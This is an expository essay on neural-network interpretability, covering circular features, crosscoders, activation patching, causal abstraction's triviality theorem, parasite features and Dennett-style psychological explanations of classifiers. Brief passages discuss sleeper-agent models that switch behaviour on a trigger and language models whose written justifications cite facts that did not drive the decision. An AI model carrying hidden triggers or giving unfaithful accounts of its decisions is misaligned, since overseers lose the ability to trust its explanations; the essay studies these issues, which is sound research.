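A sparse autoencoder represents each feature as a single direction whose activation varies in strength. Engels and colleagues looked for features that do not fit this description and found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. The months form a circle too.

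A circle needs two coordinates, but so do many pairs of unrelated features. Engels and colleagues therefore define when a feature with several dimensions is reducible. It is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it falls into two parts that satisfy one of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example, if knowing one tells us nothing about the other.
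- The parts are never active together. An example is a representation of dog breeds with a separate direction for each breed.

If no rotation achieves either, the feature is irreducible. Points on a circle fail the first condition because one coordinate narrows the other down to two values. They fail the second because no straight line contains most of the points, as one would if one part were usually zero. Real activations are noisy, so the researchers measured how close a feature came to meeting each condition. They grouped similar directions in GPT-2's autoencoder dictionary into 1,000 clusters and ranked these by irreducibility. The clusters for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 28.

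An autoencoder built for single directions can still reveal a circle. It learns many directions around the circle, so that one or a few are enough for each day. Two directions would be enough to describe the circle, but most days would then need both at once, which the penalty discourages. Learning many directions instead of two is a kind of feature splitting, and clustering groups these directions back together.

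A linear probe could still make it look as if each day has its own direction, because a straight line can separate any one day on the circle from the other six. It can also separate any run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday. A linear rule can pick out 44 of the 128 possible sets of days, the number given by the formula in Cruciani's thesis for seven points in a plane.

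To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They trained a probe to map the activations for the starting day to a point on a circle. They then replaced that point with the one for another day and set the rest of the activations to their average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire layer did. When they placed the activations at other points in the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle, as we would expect if the model reads the day from the angle.

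GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 of the answers right, about as many as guessing would get. So a model can have the circle without being able to use it for this task. The circle may come from the way days appear in text, or GPT-2 may use it for something else.

The experiments also provide some support for sparse autoencoders. The researchers repeated the intervention in layer 8 of Mistral, using the plane they had found by clustering the autoencoder's dictionary. The average shift was 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the probe trained directly on the activations. When they applied both to layer 6, the probe's shift disappeared, while the plane's was 2.32. The plane had apparently captured something that stays the same from layer to layer. This is better evidence than a recognisable name, though it concerns one feature in one model.

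### Concentric codes and the replies

Circles refute the strong form of the hypothesis if a feature must be a single direction. Its defenders reply that this definition is too narrow, because a circle lies in a plane, and the model can add that plane's contents to those of other planes and directions. Engels and colleagues agree, writing that their features are linear in that they occupy a small linear subspace of the activations, and nonlinear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. On this view, the useful claim is that activations are sums of many small, nearly separate pieces, each of which can have any shape.

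The reply seems right, but accepting it means losing the convenience of the strong form. If features were single directions, we could measure how active each one was with a single number. With a circle, we have to know its shape before we can interpret the numbers, and a category such as "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" is again nonlinear within the piece. Engels and colleagues found few other recognisable examples and do not know whether more exist. Their method might miss them, or the features might have too many dimensions for us to recognise them.

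Concentric codes are harder to accommodate. Lee and colleagues cite Csordás and colleagues, who found that gated recurrent units stored an item's position in concentric layers, like those of an onion. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and update a running list of activations. In such a code, position depends on distance from the centre, so items in a middle position lie on a shell between inner and outer shells. No flat surface separates a middle shell from both neighbours, for the same reason that no threshold on h1 separates 1 from 0 and 2.

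The concentric codes could count as linear if we treat distance from the centre as the natural feature, as with the squared distance in the gravity example. But if we may redefine a feature by any nonlinear formula after seeing the activations, every code becomes linear and the hypothesis no longer excludes anything. The Othello result avoids this objection because "mine" and "yours" come from the rules of the game, and because the directions also changed the predicted moves. A new coding that passes such a test is justified, whatever its shape. The concentric codes come from recurrent networks, so they are also only indirect evidence about today's language models, most of which use a different architecture.

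### Interactions between features

Even if every category in a layer had its own direction, the next layer could still combine them in ways that a list of features does not show. In the loan classifier, for example, h2 is 1 only if a and b both hold, so a list that treats a and b separately will misdescribe h2.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a measure of this error. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. It combines their activations into one list of features and reconstructs every layer from that list, so a feature that spans several layers appears once instead of once per layer. For a given input, the measure takes the feature that contributes most to a hidden unit and treats the contributions of all the others as interaction.

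The researchers worked mainly with a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature provided an average of 30% of the total contributions to a unit, and keeping only that feature at each unit recovered 10% of the full reconstruction's performance. They then added a penalty on the other contributions during training, which raised the largest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. A stronger penalty raised the share to 92% but increased the reconstruction error by 25%. At one moderate setting, the largest feature alone recovered 63% of the full reconstruction's performance.

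These results mean that different dictionaries can describe the same activations about equally well while breaking them into quite different features. This makes it harder to say that any one dictionary is the model's own. The penalty helps anyone who wants a simple description, because it selects a dictionary whose features rarely occur together. At higher penalty settings, however, the full reconstruction in one layer recovered only half as much of the model's performance as it did without the penalty.

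The measure also covers more than "interaction" in the sense of what remains after adding up separate effects. At h1 = ReLU(a + b), the contributions of a and b simply add, yet the measure would count the smaller one, or either if they are equal, as interaction. It is an upper limit on the error from treating features separately, and the actual error may be much smaller. The researchers compared it with a measure based on Shapley–Taylor indices, which subtract the separate effects but take exponentially longer to compute. They found that removing features according to either measure had similar results.

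The strongest reason to look for interactions is that a later layer can compute a category like "exactly one change" from features in an earlier one. A dictionary for the earlier layer could correctly list "changed address" and "changed employer" but not include that category. *Interactions between crosscoder features* also reports preliminary evidence of significant interactions in sleeper agents, models that researchers have trained to change their behaviour when a trigger appears in the input. A trigger that matters only in combination with something else would be a natural place to look for a category that no single feature contains.

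## Showing that the category produced a particular output

Finding "exactly one change" in the activations of the invented loan classifier shows that the model contains the category, but not that the category led to a particular refusal. To show that, we have to change the category's value while the model runs, which is called an intervention, and see whether the decision changes. Intervening is easy with two hidden units. In a large network, researchers first have to find what to change, and a flexible enough search can succeed even when the category is not there.

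### Present, active and decisive

A model can have a category that isn't active for a particular applicant, and even an active category may not determine the output. The value c is h1 − 2·h2, so setting it to 0 means changing the activations of the two units, for example from Ana's (1, 0) to (0, 0).

| Applicant | Intervention | c | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (one change, no steady income) | none | 1 | −1 | refuse |
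| Ana | set c to 0 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| One change, steady income | none | 1 | 1 | approve |
| One change, steady income | set c to 0 | 0 | 4 | approve |
| Both changes, no steady income | none | 0 | 2 | approve |
| Both changes, no steady income | set h2 to 0 | 2 | −4 | refuse |

Setting c to 0 changes the decision for Ana but not for the applicant with one change and a steady income, so the category was decisive only for Ana.

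Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" to sort claims about networks by the evidence they need. They apply it to language models that refuse harmful requests. If certain activations correlate with refusals, we can use them to predict refusals. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusals under the conditions tested. Neither finding is enough to show whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt.

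In the loan classifier, setting c to 0 for all eight applicants changes two decisions, an average effect of 25%. The category is active for four applicants, and we cannot tell from the average whether Ana is one of the two for whom it was decisive. Joshi and colleagues consider most claims about single cases unverifiable without controlled supervision. We can check Ana's case by running the same form again with c changed, because we know exactly what c is. Researchers can also rerun a prompt through a language model, but they can seldom be sure that their change affected only the category they intended.

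### Removing a unit and copying a value

Ablation means removing part of a network, usually by setting its activation to zero. The last row of the table shows how this can mislead. The applicant has changed both address and employer, so h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Deleting h2 makes c equal 2, a value the network never produces, and the score falls to −4, a refusal. This correctly predicts the effect of a fault in h2, but someone who took it as an explanation might conclude that the applicant was approved for having made both changes. Applicants with no changes also score 2. The refusal comes from a combination of activations that no applicant has, in which h1 counts two changes and h2 does not correct for them. Replacing h2 with its average has a similar problem. If the four combinations of changes are equally common, the average is 0.25, so c is 1.5 and the score is −2.5.

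An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, instead fixes a variable at the value it would take if the model received a different input (Geiger, Harding and Icard, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, 2025). The altered input is the base, and the value is copied from the source. If Ana is the base and an applicant with both changes is the source, copying c sets her c to 0 and gives her a score of 2.

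Copying can create a combination of values that no input produces, even though some input produces each copied value. If we copy only h2 from the same source, Ana's activations become (1, 1), her c becomes −1, and her score becomes 5, which is higher than any real applicant's.

Interchange interventions can distinguish the two invented classifiers, even though they make identical decisions. Suppose we hypothesize that a classifier first computes whether there was exactly one change, then refuses the applicant if there was and they have no steady income. If we copy the category from a source applicant to a base applicant, the decision should depend on the source's changes and the base's income. The original classifier passes this test for all 64 pairs of applicants.

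The second classifier's hidden layer fails this test. With Ana as the base, we can use two applicants with a steady income as sources, one with a single change and one with none. The hypothesis predicts that Ana will be refused with the first source and approved with the second. But g1 and g2 are 0 for both sources, so whichever of these values we copy, both sources have the same effect on Ana's result, and one of the two predictions must be wrong.

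### Searching for the right place to intervene

In a large network nobody knows in advance which combination of units to copy. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and other researchers introduced, learns one. It works as follows:

- Researchers write down an algorithm for the task with an intermediate variable, such as "exactly one change".
- They choose a layer of the network and decide how many coordinates the variable may occupy.
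- They rotate the layer's activations, copy the chosen coordinates from a source to a base, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
- They adjust the rotation, but not the network, until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions for as many pairs as possible.
- They test the rotation on new pairs. The share of correct outputs is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In the loan classifier, the search could find a rotation with (1, −2), the direction of c, as one of its axes, and the accuracy would be 100%. Copying c = 0 into Ana's activations this way changes them from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.4). No applicant has these activations either, but that doesn't invalidate the test here, because the score depends on h1 and h2 only through c.

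Attribution graphs trace a single output back through the network. Researchers usually replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from sparse features, then draw the features active on one input, with arrows for their contributions to one another and to the output. For the applicant with both changes, a graph of the loan classifier would show −6 from h1 and +6 from h2. If it treated c as a single feature, it would show a contribution of 0. The arrows help researchers decide which interventions to try, but they describe the substitute, so researchers still have to test those interventions in the original network.

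### Necessary and sufficient causes

An intervention can test whether a category was necessary or sufficient for an output. Setting c to 0 shows that the category was necessary for Ana's refusal. To test sufficiency, we can copy c = 1 into an applicant with no changes. If the applicant has no steady income, the score falls from 2 to −1 and the decision becomes a refusal. If the applicant has one, the score falls from 4 to 1 and the approval stands. The category is therefore sufficient for refusal only if the applicant lacks a steady income.

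Ablation tests whether a category is necessary for an output, though only for the replacement value used. Interchange interventions can test either necessity or sufficiency, depending on which way the value is copied. Researchers use distributed alignment search to find coordinates that control the output when copied, which is a form of sufficiency, but it does not test whether those coordinates are necessary in normal operation. An attribution graph alone does not establish necessity or sufficiency.

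Testing one cause at a time fails when there are two sufficient causes. An applicant with no changes and a steady income has a score of 4. Setting c to 1 lowers the score to 1, and removing the steady income lowers it to 2, so the applicant is still approved either way. Doing both lowers it to −1, and the applicant is rejected. Either fact was enough for approval, so someone who tested them separately would find no reason for the decision.

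Backup pathways cause a similar problem. A second part of the network does little until researchers remove the first, then takes over its work. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models can compensate for removed components, so a small loss of accuracy does not prove that a component was unused. Removing several parts together would reveal a backup if researchers chose the right ones. But the 37 units that matched "airplane" in Freiesleben's example already form 666 pairs and about 137 billion possible sets.

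*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) mentions an argument by Mueller that one part of a network can depend causally on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third. The applicant with both changes and a steady income is an example. The change of address was necessary for h2 to be active, and h2 was necessary for the approval, since deleting it lowers the score from 4 to −2. Yet the change of address was not necessary for the approval, because without it h1 would have fallen along with h2, and the score would have been 1. We therefore cannot combine the results of separate interventions into one explanation without testing the whole path.

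### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the theory behind these tests. It defines what it means for a network to carry out a simpler algorithm. Let N be the network and A the algorithm, and let τ be a map that translates each state of the network into a state of the algorithm. A second map, ω, translates interventions on N into interventions on A. In Geiger and colleagues' version, the two match exactly if, for every permitted intervention i,

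τ(Run(N with i)) = Run(A with ω(i))

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. Every state of the algorithm must also correspond to some state of the network.

In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units. This is too strict for the loan classifier, because c and any other variable in the hidden layer would have to share h1 and h2. Sutter and colleagues (2025) therefore use distributed abstractions, which first apply an alignment map to each layer. This map is a reversible change of coordinates for the activations. Each variable then gets its own group of the new coordinates. The rotation in distributed alignment search is one kind of alignment map. Researchers usually also limit the interventions to values that actual inputs produce.

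The definition does not specify which kinds of alignment map are allowed. Most researchers use rotations or other linear maps, relying on the linear representation hypothesis. But a network might store a category nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss it. This raises the question of what happens if we allow any reversible map.

### The triviality theorem

Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove that the test then becomes trivial. If five assumptions hold, every algorithm that solves a task is a distributed abstraction of every network that solves it, with interventions limited to values that actual inputs produce. The assumptions are:

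- The possible inputs are countable. This is true of texts, and of images whose pixels can take only a finite number of values.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never discards information about its input. The researchers prove that untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy this if their numbers have unlimited precision.
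- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output. This can fail in theory, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice.
- The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

In the proof, the activations at each layer still identify the input, so an alignment map can compute any variable in the algorithm, store its value in one coordinate, and keep all other information in the other coordinates. When researchers replace the value in that coordinate, the inverse map can produce activations that the rest of the network will turn into the output the algorithm predicts.

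We can do this by hand with the second loan classifier, which never forms the category "exactly one change" in its hidden layer. We place a layer in front of it that copies a, b and y, and use an alignment map that describes this layer by c, a and y instead. This loses no information, because b is the XOR of c and a. Ana's new coordinates are (c, a, y) = (1, 1, 0). Copying c = 0 from an applicant with no changes makes them (0, 1, 0), which the reverse map turns into a = 1, b = 1 and y = 0. This is the form of someone with both changes, and the classifier approves it, as the algorithm predicts.

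The same trick works for all 64 pairs, because the reverse map always changes the answer about the employer to fit the category we copied. This gives 100% accuracy in a layer that has processed nothing. The alignment map calculated the XOR, and the classifier only had to decide on an ordinary application form.

The second assumption is essential. No map could pass the test in the second classifier's hidden layer, because different applicants have identical activations there. Likewise, no map could find "changed address" in the original classifier's hidden layer, because applicants who changed only their address have the same activations there as those who changed only their employer. A failed search can therefore show that a layer has lost a distinction. But large networks apparently keep most of the information about their inputs for many layers, so an unrestricted search will rarely fail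 for this reason.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to learn such maps with reversible neural networks. They started with a task in which a network receives two pairs of objects, with each object described by four numbers. The network has to answer yes if the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both pairs, and no otherwise. Their three-layer network, with 16 units per layer, got more than 99% of the answers right.

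With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair separately matched the early layers well and the third layer much less well. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern, which suggested that the comparisons take place early in the network. With nonlinear maps, the match was almost perfect in every layer, so the pattern disappeared. The most complex map also reached over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

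The search failed for one algorithm, which copied the first object and then worked out the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, although the network's activations seemed to contain the necessary information. The researchers suspect that their maps were not powerful enough.

They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence introduces two people and then says that one gives something to the other, and the model must supply the recipient's name. The algorithm determines the order of the names, then uses that order to choose one. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. It also matched, less accurately, the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which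 cannot do the task.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the untrained models. They are separate evidence that a flexible map can itself perform the computation it is supposed to find in the network. Detecting every possible nonlinear category requires a flexible map, but such a map can also falsely detect categories that the network does not have.

### Limiting the map

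One reply is to allow only maps that are too simple to compute the category, so that the network must have computed it. The Pythia results give this some support. In the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model could do the task. Linear maps improved roughly as the model did and were nearly perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues (2025) find this suggestive but say they cannot formalize the intuition. The linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

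Allowing only linear maps would not have exposed the false result in the second loan classifier. A rotation is linear, and it can make one coordinate of the copied layer follow the difference a − b, which is 1 or −1 for applicants with exactly one change and 0 for the rest. The classifier approves everyone with a steady income and refuses anyone without one if the difference is not 0. Copying the difference from a source therefore passes the test for all 64 pairs, even though the classifier handles the two kinds of single change in separate units.

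Sutter and colleagues (2026) describe another way linear maps can go wrong. A map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output, into what they call a parasite feature. Suppose we add a unit m to the original loan classifier that is 1 for people who applied on a Monday and 0 for everyone else, and give it no weight in the score. A linear map can use m and c − m as its coordinates. Suppose also that the base applicant has no changes and no steady income, and applied on a Tuesday. Copying m = 1 from a Monday applicant while holding c − m at 0 forces c to become 1, and the classifier refuses the loan. The day then seems to control the decision, even though m has no effect on the score.

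To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers looked in the language model Pythia-1B for a feature that makes a verb singular or plural depending on the gender of its subject. No competent model of English should have such a feature. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. Copying the feature from a sentence about a woman to one about a man made plural verbs more likely. Rotations alone also had some effect, but much less consistently.

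Another of their examples is harder to recognize as false. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might first work out whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map could. When the researchers removed the two dimensions it had found, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs. The feature was sufficient to control the answer but apparently not necessary for adding. The researchers call this strong evidence and not proof, because the model may have backup pathways. They also do not rule out a real carry variable that the model stores nonlinearly.

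They also propose a check. They moved prompts to many points in the plane they had found with the map and recorded the outputs. For the two suspect features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does have to track, each group of inputs already lay in the region that produced its output. This check could expose many parasite features, but it needs a plane that people can inspect, and the researchers say that a parasite feature's two directions need not be at right angles.

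With a stricter limit, researchers make fewer false findings but miss more real categories. The theory of causal abstraction does not determine what the limit should be.

### Testing on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it makes explanation trivial. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map passes the test, because the map gives us a way to control the network. They argue that a good explanation should also predict what happens with inputs nobody has tried.

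Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If she does this by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, the variable we found represents at most sameness of faces, not sameness in general. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used variables found with linear maps to help predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

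The experiments on indirect objects support this requirement. When Sutter and colleagues (2025) trained and tested the nonlinear map on different names, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had learned what to do with particular names.

But an ordinary test on new examples is not enough. The high scores on untrained networks and the results for the parasite features both came from held-out test data. The new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a way that matters, and there is no general rule for choosing them. A failure is also ambiguous, since the network may have the category while the map has learned a poor way of reaching it. For the loan classifier, the requirement can't rule out the false map, because that map is correct for all eight possible applicants.

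### Comparing with untrained networks

A third reply is to accept that high accuracy proves little by itself and compare it with the accuracy on an untrained copy of the network. If the map does equally well on both, training cannot explain the accuracy. Li and colleagues took the same precaution with their probes of Othello-GPT.

With the eight-layer map, comparing the trained and untrained Pythia models is not very informative. The untrained model already scores almost 100%, so we would find no difference even if the trained model had learned exactly the algorithm we were looking for. For the two smallest models, accuracy was lower after training than before. Linear maps make the comparison more informative, but the result then depends again on restricting the map to linear functions.

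Even a large difference shows only that training made the search easier. A language model learns to distinguish men from women and singular from plural, but an untrained copy may not make either distinction well enough for a linear map to connect the two. The false rule linking gender to verbs could therefore pass the comparison easily. Researchers could also search for absurd variables in the trained model, as Sutter and colleagues (2026) did. If the method finds those too, its success with a plausible variable is much weaker evidence.

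### Stating the claim precisely

Some of the disagreement comes from treating control, location and mechanism as one claim. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match under interventions does not establish where the network represents a variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that there can be several valid alignments between the same network and algorithm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes explanations that reproduce a model's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps. With the copied layer in front, the second loan classifier matches the algorithm's outputs under every swap but does not follow the algorithm's steps.

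Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions they allow, and the hypotheses they cannot distinguish with their evidence. For Ana, the quantity is the difference in her decision when c changes from 1 to 0. The permitted interventions replace her hidden activations with those of another applicant. Every replacement with c = 0 gets her approved, while those with c = 1 leave her refused.

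Which hypotheses remain depends on which applicants we copy from. If we copy only from people with no changes, the evidence fits "exactly one change" and "at least one change" equally well, because Ana belongs to both categories and the sources belong to neither. Copying from someone with both changes distinguishes the two hypotheses. If the category were "at least one change", Ana would still be refused, but the classifier approves her.

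## The case for describing a classifier in psychological terms

When a bank employee refuses a loan, we usually ask what the employee believed about the applicant and what the bank wanted. Philosophers call this folk psychology. It explains actions by beliefs, desires, hopes and fears, and requires no knowledge of the brain. We could explain why the invented loan classifier refused Ana a loan in the same way, by saying that it wanted to avoid bad loans and believed she was unreliable. Nothing in its hidden layer obviously corresponds to wanting or believing, but some philosophers defend such descriptions because they are short and help people predict what a machine will do.

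### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. He distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances:

- The physical stance relies on the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle we could follow the electrical energy through the whole computer. In practice people take this stance mostly towards breakdowns, for example when they predict that a computer will not respond because nobody has plugged it in.
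- The design stance relies on what each part is supposed to do, and assumes that the part does it. Someone who knows the program can follow its instructions to the next move. The calculations with h1 and h2 in the loan classifier belong here.
- The intentional stance treats the machine as a rational agent. We ascribe information to it, such as the position of the pieces, and goals, such as checkmate, and then work out the most reasonable move.

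The choice between Dennett's three stances is practical. Someone playing against a chess computer might take the intentional stance towards it, a programmer who wants to improve it the design stance, and someone repairing it the physical stance. Dennett thinks it is a mistake to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs, because his definition of an intentional system requires only that we can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it. The predictions stay the same if we call the beliefs "belief-analogues" instead.

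The intentional stance depends on the assumptions that the machine works as designed and that the design is close to optimal, so it fails where the design has a weakness. Dennett expects it to be useful when the other stances are impractical and we have reason to think the design is good. For animals, natural selection provides that reason. For a classifier, the nearest equivalent is training, which adjusts the weights to fit a set of labelled examples. Training supports the assumption of good design only for cases that resemble those examples.

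### Zerilli's argument

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies Dennett's idea to systems that make or recommend decisions about people, such as whether to grant parole. His argument has five premises:

- These systems take the place of human decision-makers, so the same standards should apply to both unless there is a reason to treat them differently.
- We assess human decisions by the beliefs and goals behind them. If a council bans tall buildings, we want to know that it hoped to protect the local parks and believed a ban was necessary. We do not ask for scans of the councillors' brains.
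- Explanations of this kind are brief enough for the people affected to understand.
- They also predict behaviour, including responses to new inputs. This provides a check, because if the stated factors really produced a decision, we should be able to predict the same decision from them again.
- We can usefully describe neural networks in this way. A network's beliefs are its inputs together with the generalisations it learned in training, and its goal is to perform its task.

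He concludes that a psychological explanation is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, even if it does not match the computation.

One of his examples is a network that predicts reoffending from 80 inputs. Suppose it has learned that offenders over 21 are high-risk if their offence is above level 8 on a ten-point scale, along with a few similar rules. We could then predict a low risk score for a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence at level 7. Knowing the rules could also expose an injustice. If the network associated Hispanic heritage, or a sibling's conviction for union picketing, with a high risk of crime, an offender could challenge the score without knowing any of the weights.

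Zerilli claims only that something plays the role of beliefs when we interpret machines, not that machines literally have them. He says someone who knows about lending or sentencing must still judge whether these beliefs are reasonable. He accepts that we need a deeper explanation when the brief one predicts poorly, when the system is very simple or malfunctions, or when nobody can make sense of the correlation the system relies on. A brief explanation may also be impossible if many inputs matter about equally.

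He also accepts that explanations without psychological words may be just as good if they are brief and predict accurately. This weakens the case for psychological words in particular, because the argument mainly supports short, predictive explanations. "The classifier refuses applicants who have exactly one recent change and no steady income" is such an explanation, and it uses no psychological words.

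### Familiar and unusual cases

A psychological explanation can predict well on familiar cases and fail on new ones. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup documents about Christianity from documents about atheism. It correctly classified 94.0% of test documents from the same collection, but only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects, where guessing would get 50%. The collection contained clues, such as authors' names, that did not carry over to the web.

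If we had taken the intentional stance towards this classifier, we would have assumed its goal was to tell the two subjects apart and predicted that it would always answer correctly. Our predictions would have been right for 94.0% of the test documents and 57.3% of the web pages. More tests on the original collection would only have increased our confidence.

The loan classifier has a similar problem. An observer might say it believes that recent changes make people without a steady income a bad risk. Like one of the linear rules discussed earlier, this explanation is wrong only for applicants who have both changes and lack a steady income. If they make up 1% of applicants, the explanation is 99% accurate overall but wrong for all of them. Assuming the classifier is rational makes this error more likely, because a sensible lender who sees one change as a bad sign would be unlikely to see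 two as a good sign.

We could rescue the explanation by adding a belief that people who change both have moved for a new job. Dennett notes that when our predictions about someone fail, we tend to revise what we think they know or want before we doubt their rationality. The revised explanation fits all eight cases, but we could only write it after seeing the case the original got wrong.

Zerilli acknowledges that beliefs inferred from individual decisions may contradict one another. A change of address counts against the applicant in Ana's case, but it counts in favour of an applicant who has changed employer and has no steady income. If we state these as general beliefs, they conflict, and Dennett argues that ascribing beliefs to a system predicts nothing unless we also assume that the system believes what follows from them. The rule about exactly one change covers both cases without conflict.

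Zerilli suggests that the predictions should be at least as accurate as those we can make from the reasons people give for their own decisions, though he admits that this may be impossible to measure. Even if we could measure it, high average accuracy would not protect a small group of applicants for whom the explanation is always wrong.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Zerilli's clearest example of a psychological explanation comes from another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. He describes a deep learning model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. In his explanation, which he writes in the first person, the model believes that snow indicates a wolf, and because this picture has snow in it, concludes that the animal is a wolf. Snow is not a property of wolves, so we can see at once that this is a bad reason.

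The original experiment was more artificial than this suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained only a logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, on activations from an early layer of Inception, an image network Google had already trained. They made the classifier bad on purpose to see whether people would notice. The source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found in horse pictures is better evidence that models pick up irrelevant cues when nobody intends them to.

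The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but in the other two the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier. They then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around a single case, and answered the questions again.

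| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students looked at the same pictures twice, and no comparison group did so without explanations, so part of the improvement may have come from repetition. The explanations probably helped, but they did not involve ascribing beliefs to the classifier.

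Saying "the model believes that snow indicates a wolf" seems to add nothing useful to saying "the classifier labels a photograph 'wolf' when there is snow". The first description may even lead to worse predictions of the classifier's output. On 60 further photographs, the classifier chose the label "wolf" if there was snow or just a light background at the bottom. A person who believed that snow indicates a wolf would not apply that belief to a husky on a white carpet, but the classifier would probably label the husky a wolf.

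Psychological words may be more useful for systems with more varied behaviour. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers exactly these behaviours, but we can group them by saying that the animal desires food. By this standard, we gain little by ascribing beliefs to a thermostat, since one mechanism explains everything it does. The snow classifier is much more like the thermostat than the animal. A chess program is a better candidate for psychological description because it can pursue checkmate in many ways.

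### Parity and good faith

Zerilli argues for treating humans and machines equally because we have the same kind of access to both. Brains and neural networks both have many processes acting at once, and no simpler description captures how those processes interact. If we accept a judge's reasons without understanding her brain, he sees little point in demanding much more from a network.

But we don't really have the same access to a judge as to a network. Researchers can change one fact in a case and run even a large network again, but nobody can take a judge back to the morning of a hearing and obtain a second ruling that way. We accept a judge's stated reasons partly because we have nothing better, which is a poor argument for ignoring better evidence about a network. Zerilli could rightly reply that somebody must still summarise that evidence in a form Ana can understand, but the summary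 would be reliable because of the tests behind it, whether or not it resembled a human explanation.

Predicting behaviour from beliefs and goals also requires assuming good faith. Zerilli gives the example of a parole officer who secretly benefits from a prisoner's release, and whose decisions therefore do not follow from his beliefs about reoffending. He argues that neural networks trained on labelled examples are too simple to have deceptive motives. This still seems reasonable for an ordinary credit classifier in 2026, and the loan classifier certainly cannot have a secret goal. But an explanation of its decisions can still be inaccurate, because the explanation comes from a bank employee or an explanation method, and either can misdescribe the classifier.

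It is less safe to assume good faith in language models, which companies could also use to assess applications. Zerilli's argument concerns systems trained to reproduce labels, whereas developers also train many language models by rewarding some outputs over others. A language model can write a justification for its decision, and that justification may cite facts that made no difference. The sleeper agents mentioned earlier behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. They show that we could confirm a psychological explanation on thousands of ordinary inputs and still be wrong about the next one. They are not evidence that ordinary training produces hidden motives, because researchers trained them to behave this way.

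### Systems, rules and internal categories

People use psychological words for at least three different things. They might make any of these claims about the loan classifier:

- It wants to avoid bad loans. This describes the behaviour of the whole system.
- It believes that applicants with exactly one recent change and no steady income are bad risks. This describes a rule it has learned.
- Its value c represents the belief that an applicant is unreliable. This describes one internal category.

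Dennett's definition supports the claim about the whole system if that claim helps us predict decisions. We can test the claim about the rule by comparing it with the decisions on all eight forms. Both invented classifiers pass, since they decide every case alike. But the second classifier has no value c, so the claim about c is false of it. Because the two classifiers behave identically, successful predictions of their behaviour cannot show that the claim is true of the first.

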